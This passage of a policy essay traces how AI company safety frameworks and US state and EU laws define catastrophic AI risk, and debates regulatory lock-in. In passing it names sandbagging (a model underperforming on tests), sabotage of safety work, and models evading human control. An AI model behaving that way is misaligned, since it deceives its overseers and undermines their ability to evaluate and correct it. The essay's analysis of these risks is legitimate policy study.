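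The Frontier Model Forum offers a reasonable defense of the short list, arguing that most countries already recognize these dangers, while opinions about other AI harms depend more on culture. It sees a consensus forming around weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behavior by AI systems, but claims only that each member's framework covers at least two of those areas. Some of the agreement also comes from copying, since many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, as Williams and Freund note.

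### How many deaths make a catastrophe

The table compares the harms that different texts treat as severe enough to matter. The European row lists the events a developer must report, because the EU sets no casualty figure for the risks it calls "systemic".

| Text | Deaths or injuries | Financial damage | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
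| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Mass casualties | $500 million | Grave harm to public safety and security |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | None |
| EU, "serious incident" | One death or serious injury | Serious harm to property | Damage to infrastructure, cybersecurity, fundamental rights or the environment |
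| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | No figure | No figure | Existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" |

California's legislators treated the thresholds for a catastrophe as adjustable. According to CSIS, they lowered the death threshold in SB 53 from 100 to 50 before passing the bill, and its damage threshold is twice the one in SB 1047. An accident that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe in California but not in Britain, where the government's National Risk Register reserves "catastrophic" for events with more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage.

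Raising or lowering these numbers changes how large an event must be to qualify, but the law still covers only sudden events with measurable casualties or costs. Europe's approach differs more deeply because it includes violations of fundamental rights, which need not kill anyone or destroy anything.

CSIS slightly exaggerates the gap between European and American rules by comparing Europe's serious incidents with the American definition of catastrophic risk. A list of events to report after they happen tends to be longer than a list of disasters to plan for, and California's reporting duty also covers some deception by models that injures nobody. But the EU Code's list of risks to plan for is also wider than the American one, because it includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

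It is hard to say how much wider. In a history of AI definitions for the policy organization Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues point to a clause in the AI Act under which a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Because older and simpler software also discriminates against people, it isn't clear whether discrimination by a large new model would count, and people argued about this while drafting the Code.

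Anthropic has meanwhile stopped using figures. It explains in a footnote to the July 2026 version of its policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as any law defines it. The state laws that borrowed from voluntary policies like this one now give the phrase a much more specific meaning than Anthropic does.

### Where the words came from

Lawmakers usually borrow their terms, which can carry old assumptions. California took "foundation model" from Stanford researchers, who coined it for models that learn from broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The state dropped the technical details from the definition and added a phrase about "generality of output", which Lenhart and colleagues think probably came from the European debate over general-purpose AI.

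The executive order's term was "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" is an older security term for things with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as nuclear technology and fertilizer that can be made into explosives. Governments have usually tried to control such things by tracking the dangerous materials. The order similarly asked companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters, treating computing power somewhat like uranium. The comparison has limits, because a thief can copy a model's weights far more easily than steal uranium.

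The borrowed term also narrowed the subject. Surveillance, discrimination and mass persuasion are dual-use problems in the ordinary sense, because the same technology can help or harm people. The order's definition left them out, though other parts of the order dealt with some of them. Groups concerned with civil rights and labor complained that the order had based its most concrete category on national security alone. Trump revoked the order, but Lenhart and colleagues find the same framing in later proposals from the Commerce Department and guidance from NIST.

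Anthropic borrowed its "AI Safety Levels" from biosafety levels, the US government's grades of precaution for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The comparison suited a theory in which the model itself is the hazard. Anthropic had a category for this, "containment risks", which arise from merely possessing a powerful model. But unlike the highest biosafety levels, which deal with germs that already exist, the higher AI levels were for systems nobody had built. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, when it compared the scheme to "building the airplane while flying it".

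A more important difference now is that an AI system, unlike a virus, might become more dangerous because the laboratory relies on it to write the safety reports.

Anthropic scaled back the scheme in stages. At first a level could describe either a model or its safeguards. In October 2024 the company limited the term to safeguards, and in March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each new level in advance, because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Since February 2026 it has used the levels only for safeguards that already exist, because it found lists of future controls too rigid.

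The term "responsible scaling" spread more widely than the safety levels did. In 2023, Anthropic answered questions from the British government under the heading *Responsible Capability Scaling*. California's legislators chose a blander name for this kind of document, "frontier AI framework", but kept the term "catastrophic risk" for its subject.

### What a definition leaves uncounted

OpenAI's 2025 framework explains how the company decides which dangers to track most closely. A capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

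- **Plausible:** someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the capability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the level in the table above.
- **Net new:** people couldn't already do the same thing with tools from about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm comes at once, or nobody could feasibly repair it.

Requiring thresholds to be measurable is sensible, because a threshold is useless if no one can tell when a model has crossed it. But the requirement also draws attention away from dangers nobody can measure yet, which makes it less likely that anyone will find a way to measure them.

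For example, OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear weapons in 2025 and made them a "research category", meaning an area it would study without setting formal thresholds. One reason was that building a bomb takes rare materials and expertise. Another was that nobody can fully study the problem without access to classified information, a reason unrelated to how bad a nuclear attack would be.

OpenAI's research categories are a partial remedy, since the company promises to develop threat models and tests for them. They include several other immature subjects, such as "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in tests than it would in real use.

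Staffing can reinforce a company's first choice of which danger to study. Anthropic started with biological weapons in 2023 and worked with biosecurity experts to decide what to test. A company with such a team will learn more about biological weapons, and its next framework will probably discuss them in more detail. In July 2026, two of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerned chemical and biological weapons. Those weapons may deserve the attention, but the company would probably know more about other dangers if it had hired different experts first.

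Suppose someone uses a model to run thousands of fake local news sites and changes the result of a close election. Nobody dies and nobody loses property, so this isn't a catastrophe under California's law, and a developer's framework there doesn't need to address it. A developer that follows the EU Code does have to consider large-scale manipulation. Ten years later, a researcher studying whether such campaigns had become more common might find useful records in the EU but none in California.

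Others would still collect evidence, since OpenAI, journalists and academics all investigate influence operations that use OpenAI's products. But their findings have no agreed place in the decision to release a model. A biology test can trigger stronger safeguards by showing that a model has crossed an existing threshold, while a study of fake news sites can only persuade someone to write a threshold.

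### An objection from risk management

Siméon Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, argued that companies had no need to invent a new approach. Campos, who worked on AI standards, compared the new policies with ISO 31000, a general international standard for managing risk. Under a standard process of this kind, an organization takes roughly these steps:

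1. It decides how much risk it will accept.
2. It lists everything that could go wrong.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe each possibility is.
4. It reduces the risks until they are within the limit.
5. It keeps checking, and reports to the people who bear the risk.

Anthropic had named a few dangerous capabilities and described safeguards for them. It hadn't set a limit on the overall chance of disaster, and it had no systematic method for finding dangers that its staff hadn't thought of.

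Campos drew a comparison with nuclear power. The US regulator requires that a reactor design be expected to suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. A country with 100 such reactors should expect about one such accident a century, and its citizens can argue about whether that is acceptable. Anthropic wrote that a model at its third safety level was "unlikely" to survive by itself in the real world. Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

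To get better numbers, Campos suggested asking independent forecasters and experts for estimates, such as the yearly chance that a particular government steals a model, and noted that nuclear engineers had estimated risks when they had few accidents to learn from. The Frontier Model Forum says that most estimates of frontier AI risk are still qualitative and that the numerical ones often depend on expert opinion. An expert's estimate of 1 percent could be badly wrong, but it is specific enough for outsiders to dispute, which "unlikely" is not.

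(Campos didn't think the existing standards were good enough either. People who work on medical devices, for example, consider them extremely weak.)

Campos also objected to the name "responsible scaling", which implied, before anyone had run a test, that the company would keep building larger models and that doing so would be responsible. Campos expected policymakers to accept a weak version because it seemed to promise safety without slowing anyone down, and warned against "locking in regulation a bad framework". Campos proposed calling the documents "voluntary safety commitments", stating plainly that they weren't a recommendation for public policy, and pointing to a separate list of measures that would be sufficient.

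Paul Christiano, who had developed the idea of these policies with ARC Evals, accepted part of this. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he estimated that a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold, but agreed that a company creating a 1 percent risk of extinction could hardly call itself responsible, so the name might be wrong. He still expected the policies to help regulators by revealing what companies were doing and getting people used to the idea that serious precautions might be necessary.

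In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, went further and called for governments to enact good policies of this kind. Replying to Campos, he agreed that the existing policies were insufficient but thought enacting them would make it easier to pass better rules later. He thought Campos's worry made sense only if AI advanced so fast that governments never got another chance, and he expected AI's growing economic importance to keep giving them new chances.

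As Hubinger expected, legislators in several states and in Congress have returned to the subject repeatedly since 2023, but they have mostly repeated one definition of catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws sets a probability of disaster above which a company's risk is unacceptable. Campos's fear about the name has proved less accurate than the fear about the substance.

Companies have since adopted some of what Campos wanted. Anthropic now calls its policy a "voluntary framework". Its industry recommendations resemble the separate list of measures Campos asked for, and its promises about competitors resemble Campos's proposal that companies commit to stronger measures if all their rivals do. Both resemblances may be coincidences. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic estimates the overall level of risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

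OpenAI's legal document is even closer to standard risk management. Its steps are identifying risks, analyzing them, deciding whether to accept them, and reducing them. OpenAI credits international AI standards and NIST's risk management guidance as well as METR's original proposal. The document's section on accepting risk refers to "acceptable levels", but OpenAI hasn't published a number for the limit that Campos thought should come first.

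### What joined the list and what left it

The next table follows the main dangers through two companies' documents and the state laws.

| Danger | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's documents | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Kept, with separate thresholds for known and novel weapons since 2026 | Kept | Included |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Removed in 2026 | A research category since 2025, but listed in the 2026 legal document | Included |
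| Cyberattack | Under assessment earlier, then no longer mentioned from 2026 | Kept | Included |
| Persuasion or manipulation | No threshold | Dropped in 2025, but listed in the 2026 legal document | Not included |
| Models acting against human wishes | Sabotage added in 2026 | Several research categories in 2025, and loss of control in the 2026 legal document | Loss of control included |

OpenAI's first framework had a separate threshold for persuasion. The top grade was for a model that could "convince almost anyone" to act against their natural interest. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* reported that OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion by April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it wouldn't release a model above medium, so when it stopped tracking persuasion, its models were one grade away from being held back. The timing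 is awkward, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion for that reason.

OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the dangers of persuasion needed a response from society as a whole. The company kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation. Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI safety researcher, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI."

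In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found only one criterion that might exclude persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He objected that persuasion might be impossible to undo because the people it had worked on wouldn't want to undo it. This argument is strong for the model described in OpenAI's old top grade but weaker for ordinary propaganda, which people can expose and sometimes correct.

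Mowshowitz also regretted that the 2025 version dropped the "unknown unknowns" category. The earlier version had counted unidentified dangers as a risk in their own right, which was at least a reminder that the list might be incomplete. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI would revise the framework once it had identified a new danger.

OpenAI's 2026 legal document lists manipulation as a risk again, apparently because of the EU Code, but still sets no capability levels for it. European law changed which risks the company lists more than how it reasons about them.

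State law has similarly kept nuclear and radiological weapons in safety frameworks. OpenAI's legal document lists them alongside chemical and biological weapons, although the company admits that it builds safeguards mainly against those two. A developer can drop a danger from its voluntary policy, but its legal framework must still address any danger named in the statute.

The list of dangers in a safety policy may reveal little about a company's behavior, as Anthropic's treatment of cyberattacks shows. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, no longer mentioned cyber operations and did not explain why. Two months later, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The July version of the policy still had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic had acted on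 a danger outside its main safety policy, but outsiders had no published threshold against which to judge the decision.

### New names, and new meanings for old ones

Official bodies have changed their vocabulary more visibly than companies have. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The international AI Safety Summit of 2023 became the AI Action Summit in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in 2026.

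CAISI's work has changed less than its name. It still tests models before release, and in 2026 it extended its agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The summits changed their focus as well as their titles, moving away from safety toward investment, adoption and countries' control over their own technology, according to CSIS. A new name can therefore accompany a real change of purpose or almost none.

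Anthropic did the reverse by keeping the phrase "catastrophic risks" while changing its account of what causes them. Its first policy focused on capabilities with which a model could directly cause devastation. The sabotage threshold added in 2026 depends partly on how people use a model, including how heavily they rely on it and what it can access. The same model might cross the threshold at a company where it helps train its successor but not at one where it answers customers' emails. Anthropic accordingly labels the column "capability or usage threshold".

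The harm is also less direct. Sabotage counts if it substantially raises the chance of a later global catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt at the time. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions rapid changes in the global balance of power, which are hard to separate from the broad social processes that the 2023 footnote excluded. In its argument for dropping its pause commitment, the company attributes the danger to the behavior of the whole industry rather than to any one model.

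These changes alter the underlying theory, and Anthropic made them in less than three years through the same process it uses to correct a threshold. So the claim that framing is the hardest layer to change looks wrong for company policies, at least for beliefs about what causes harm.

The claim is better supported for beliefs about which harms matter. Both companies still reserve these frameworks for catastrophes and deal with bias, misinformation and most everyday harms elsewhere. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's notice about Astra, still treated the model's capabilities as the source of danger. American legislators added loss of control to the list of harms in SB 53, but they haven't added any slow or widely scattered harm.

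The original framing may have lasted because it was largely right. The 2023 executive order warned about automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and about models that evade human control, and by the summer of 2026 both had happened. A framing should last if it predicts events well. But the evidence is skewed toward those dangers, because companies built tests for them and had much less reason to build tests for others.

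Europe may provide a fairer test. Many of the same companies sell the same models there, and European rules call for them to report serious harm to people's health, their fundamental rights and the environment, even when there are fewer than 50 casualties. If those reports reveal serious harm that American laws miss, legislators in California, New York and Illinois will have evidence about their definition that their own laws would not have produced.

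## Whether skeptics and worriers are arguing about different layers

People who worry about lock-in and people who don't can both find evidence for their view. Companies have rewritten large parts of their safety frameworks since 2023, while three state legislatures have copied one definition of catastrophic risk. Both groups could be right if the worriers mean the framing of statutes and the skeptics mean thresholds in company policies. But this doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because many of the people who have written about lock-in say which layer and instrument they mean, and the two groups overlap too much in what they discuss.

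### What the worriers think will harden

One prominent warning about early choices is an argument for acting sooner. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, bases this warning on the history of the internet. Engineers designed the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other, although researchers were already calling for better security in the 1970s. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, but it copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. By the time the internet had become a commercial network, its security flaws "had effectively become locked in."

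In this story, a technology became locked in, and there was hardly any law that could have been locked in with it. The story is good evidence that missing safeguards can become permanent, but much weaker evidence that a premature safety law would.

Bommasani and colleagues treat statutes as revisable. They want legislators to be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as its value. They also recommend starting incident reporting with a narrow list of harms and widening it later, and note that California has amended its data breach law several times to cover more kinds of information. SB 53 started with a narrow list but gave no agency the power to widen it, although the researchers had suggested considering this.

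Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, fear the opposite, that legislators will act too soon. They call statutes "sticky" because companies reorganize around them and the people who handle compliance gain an interest in keeping them, much as Pierson would predict. Statutes also spread, as when California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard. The health harms of flame-retardant chemicals became clear only later. Dickinson and Frazier's main AI example is the compute threshold, which they expect to cover many more models than legislators intended.

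Dickinson and Frazier would leave most AI harms to the courts, which can apply old principles such as negligence to new facts. Bommasani and colleagues think the Morris case shows the weakness of this approach, because a lawsuit deals with one incident at a time. If legislators do act, Dickinson and Frazier want laws that expire unless renewed, take effect only when an agency can enforce them, and require a later review of whether they worked.

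Other writers have a narrower worry. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even if an expert regulator updated the compute threshold regularly, it would still be a poor proxy for danger. Leicht wrote *A Moving Target* just after the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht opposed the ban but didn't think anyone knew enough to write a comprehensive law, because it wasn't clear whether such a law should regulate models, systems or labs. Leicht didn't have these doubts about transparency rules and safety protocols, which should be useful however the technology develops.

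Maldonado wants a federal office to keep the definition of a frontier model up to date, but wants these laws to stay focused on catastrophes and leave discrimination and surveillance to other laws. When Williams and Freund warned against settling too early on one approach, they were talking about company policies. Siméon Campos warned in 2023 that regulation might lock in the inadequate way those policies manage risk. Lawfare also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying it is "very easy to set rules about the wrong things", which could apply to any layer.

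### What the less worried have said

Few people have argued outright that fears of lock-in are overstated. CSIS comes close when it calls the states test beds and recommends letting their frameworks evolve. Its evidence is that states have tried strict rules and abandoned them. For instance, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement. Yet CSIS also suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on other states' bills, so it belongs partly with the skeptics and partly with the worriers.

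In October 2026, OpenAI called for governments to establish safeguards that already have broad support, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI improves. Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, had already set out the company's plan in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Under that plan, states would converge on common safeguards, and Congress would then adopt them nationally. Lehane added that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place."

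That statement of intent needs a mechanism. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a blueprint for federal law, proposes one. The blueprint calls for institutions that can experiment, take in new evidence and update standards, according to the excerpts Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

*For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib 2025) comes closest to a direct reply about statutes. In it, Peter Salib, a law professor, defends New York's original RAISE Act against critics including Frazier, and SB 1047 against critics including Ball. The critics had complained about vague terms, overstretched regulators and burdens on small companies. Salib calls these complaints "fully general objections" that would apply to any law. He points out that both bills left companies to choose their own safeguards, and that Congress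 could still override the states if bad laws began to multiply. He is clearly less afraid of an imperfect first law than his opponents are, though he doesn't use the term "lock-in".

Evan Hubinger's 2023 reply to Campos addressed lock-in more directly. He expected governments to get further chances to improve any policy they enacted.

The table sorts these statements by layer and instrument.

| Source | Concern or proposal | Layer | Instrument |
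|---|---|---|---|
| **More worried** | | | |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Early design choices that leave out safety | Mainly architecture | Statutes, and the technology itself |
| Dickinson and Frazier | Hasty laws, such as those that rely on compute | Parameters and architecture | Statutes |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | A trigger that updates can't repair | Architecture | Statutes and agency rules |
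| Leicht | Choosing between models, systems and labs | Architecture | Comprehensive statutes |
| Maldonado | An outdated definition of "frontier model" | Parameters and architecture | Statutes |
| Williams and Freund | Settling on one approach | Architecture | Company policies |
| Campos | A poor method of managing risk | Architecture and framing | Company policies copied into law |
| **Less worried** | | | |
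| CSIS | States as test beds | Parameters and architecture | Statutes |
| OpenAI | Rules now, stronger rules later | Standards, otherwise unspecified | Statutes and public institutions |
| Lehane | Convergence without freezing | Unspecified | Statutes |
| Salib | Passing a good but imperfect law | Parameters and architecture | Statutes |
| Hubinger | Enacting imperfect policies and improving them | The framework as a whole | Company policies copied into law |

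Another reader might code some of these differently, especially the broad statements. A dozen statements are too few to show how common each view is, but enough to test whether the camps are arguing about different layers.

### Do they mean different layers?

Leicht fits this explanation best, having welcomed transparency rules while doubting that anyone could yet choose the right target for a larger law. Someone who defended SB 53 as a modest disclosure law could agree with both views.

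The explanation also fits part of OpenAI's disagreement with Ball and Ramakrishnan. An institution that updates standards can correct a threshold that is too high or too low, but it can't easily help if training compute is the wrong thing to measure, unless the law also lets it choose a different trigger.

Salib's point about safeguards has a similar limit, because a company that chooses its own safeguards still has no say in which companies the law covers. Salib challenged critics to describe a better law and give some reason to expect it from Congress. Less than three weeks later, Ball and Ramakrishnan published sample wording for a trigger based on a company's spending. They weren't answering Salib, but their wording met the first half of the challenge by describing a better law.

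But skeptics and worriers sometimes disagree about the same layer. The experiments that interest CSIS include compulsory audits and shutdown powers, which are part of a framework's architecture. CSIS is hopeful about such rules, while Leicht and Williams and Freund are worried about this layer and expect its rules to be hard to change.

Hardly anyone in the table worries about the problem framing, although theories of policy change suggest it should be the hardest layer to change. Campos is an exception, but Maldonado wants to keep the present framing because a wider one would turn the frontier category into a "catch-all". If most people in the debate think catastrophe is the right subject for these laws, they have no reason to worry about locking it in.

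### Do they mean different instruments?

This explains why some evidence persuades one worrier and not another. Anthropic's many revisions are a good answer to Williams and Freund, who were discussing company policies and welcomed the company's willingness to change. But the revisions do little to answer Dickinson and Frazier, whose argument is about laws that a company can't rewrite.

But it doesn't explain why the camps disagree, because both are mostly talking about statutes. Salib defended a state bill, CSIS compared state bills, and OpenAI wants Congress to legislate.

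### Or do they disagree about the same thing?

Salib, like Dickinson and Frazier, thought one state's law could matter beyond its borders. Salib suggested that other states might copy a well-drafted law because that would be easier than writing an incompatible one. States did later copy, but from California rather than New York. Dickinson and Frazier worried about market power, because companies may follow a large state's rule everywhere even if no other legislature adopts it. They also expected inertia to keep a badly designed law in place, whereas Salib thought it could still be removed.

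Salib relied on Congress to override bad state rules. Two weeks after his article appeared, the Senate rejected a proposed ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. This wasn't a clean test, since no state had yet enacted a frontier safety law and the ban covered much more than safety. But it does show that the power to override the states is of little use without the votes. Overriding a bad rule also wouldn't put a better one in its place, and Salib thought Congress was unlikely to pass AI safety rules soon.

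Lehane's plan also depends on Congress. In the toy example with six jurisdictions, each state that adopts the common rule makes leaving less attractive for the others. Convergence would therefore make the rules harder for any one state to change, unless Congress acted or several states moved together. Hubinger and Campos had the same kind of disagreement in 2023 about whether governments would get a second chance.

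This third explanation fits the direct exchanges best, but neither side has much evidence about how often legislatures strengthen or correct an early law. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a brief literature review that found some weak rules that were followed by strong ones and some that were not. Even where strong rules followed, a change in public attitudes might have produced both laws. The most rigorous study the review found was a 1983 meta-analysis of whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Its results were mixed, and findings about individuals are weak evidence about legislatures.

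### Which mistake would cost more

Two people could agree about how hard laws are to change and still disagree about when to pass one. Lehane thinks the greater risk now is waiting too long, while Dickinson and Frazier think lawmakers are much more likely to go wrong by acting rashly.

Suppose a legislature can pass a rule now, with a 50 percent chance of getting it wrong, or wait three years and get it right. Each year without a rule causes 2 units of harm, each year under the wrong rule causes 3, and the right rule causes none. Waiting causes 6 units of harm (3 × 2). Acting now causes an average of 1.5 units for every year that a mistake would last (0.5 × 3), so it is the better choice if the legislature would fix a mistake in less than four years.

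Someone who expects a mistaken rule to be corrected in two years should act now, and someone who expects the correction to take ten should wait. But if each year without a rule caused 10 units of harm, waiting would cause 30, and acting now would be better even if a mistake lasted 19 years. A person who thought AI very dangerous could accept everything Dickinson and Frazier believe about how hard statutes are to change and still want a law immediately.

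Both camps would allow rules to change, but they also mean different things by flexibility. OpenAI speaks of strengthening rules over time, which makes it easier to add duties. Dickinson and Frazier prefer a clause that would remove a rule unless someone showed that it was working.

### Could anything refute the layered view?

Skeptics can reasonably object that sorting a framework into layers lets worriers answer any revision by pointing to a deeper layer that hasn't changed. If Anthropic rewrites a threshold, a worrier can call it only a parameter. If Anthropic drops its promise to pause, the worrier can say that the framing is the same. If Anthropic changes its account of what causes catastrophes, the worrier can point to its unchanged view of which harms matter. If a deeper layer is always available, no revision could count against lock-in. Lock-in would then be the kind of fully general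 objection that Salib complained about, since every law contains something that nobody has changed yet.

Answering this requires stating beforehand what would count as a deep change. One possible test is whether the new text would change how the case is handled if the facts, numbers and lists stayed the same.

- **Architecture** has changed if the same facts now bring a different model or company under a duty, make the duty fall due at a different moment, let someone else judge the result, or call for a different kind of response.
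- **Problem framing** has changed if the rules now count a kind of harm that they would previously have ignored at any size, or address a cause that they had left out. Dropping such a harm or cause counts too.

Anyone claiming lock-in also has to specify which instrument they mean, such as a company policy or a statute. A single deep change to a rule in a company's policy shows that the rule wasn't locked in there, but it doesn't refute a claim about statutes.

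Under its old policy, Anthropic had implied that it would stop if a model crossed one of its thresholds before the safeguards were ready. Under the new one, it can usually continue if it explains its reasoning. Removing the pause commitment was a deep change because it altered the required response to the same facts. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so the company's likely behavior may have changed less than the policy's text, but the worrier still can't dismiss the revision as shallow.

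Illinois's audit duty also passes the test, because it adds an outside auditor to a job that California leaves to the attorney general alone. Illinois put the audit into a new law, though, rather than amending an old one. Its example shows that a state can copy California's text without keeping all of its architecture, but not that California could easily add audits now that companies have organized their compliance around SB 53.

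New York amended a law it had already enacted to remove distilled models from its coverage. This is a deep change under the test, because the same model would be covered before the amendment but not after it. However, the act had not taken effect, so companies had little reason to build anything around the old text and could switch easily.

The pause commitment and the audit duty are a weak check on this test because both were known before it was written. Future amendments to SB 53 would be a fairer check. Requiring audits, requiring public reports before internal use, or counting slow and scattered harms would each be a deep change, while raising the compute threshold would not.

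Two of the California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September 2026, after the legislature had passed them, come close to requiring audits. As Lehane describes them, SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. They would make an audit requirement easier to introduce, but a law that sets who may act as an auditor doesn't by itself require a developer to hire one.

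### When a number is also part of the framing

This test is hard to apply to damage figures because they are numbers that help define a catastrophe. A cyberattack that caused $700 million in damage would have met SB 1047's $500 million threshold but falls short of SB 53's $1 billion.

Lowering California's figure further could change what the law is about, even if nothing else in it changed. At $100 million, the law would cover more attacks but would still be about disasters. At $200, it could cover a single online scam carried out by an AI agent without human oversight, which would make it a law about petty fraud.

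So a change to a number can be deep if it is large enough. A reasonable test is whether the law's existing duties still suit the events it covers. A developer can plan for a $500 million attack in much the same way as for a $1 billion one, so the difference between the two bills is a parameter. But it couldn't sensibly assess every $200 scam as a catastrophic risk, so a change that large would alter the framing.

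Some harms would fall outside the definition at any dollar threshold. If California lowered its threshold to one dollar, the definition still wouldn't cover an election swung by fake news sites. To cover it, legislators would have to add another kind of harm, which changes the framing even if it takes only a few words.

Anthropic created a different problem by removing its figures altogether. Outsiders could once compare a predicted disaster with "thousands of deaths". Now Anthropic decides what counts as catastrophic without a published number, so the edit also changed the architecture by giving the company more of the judging.
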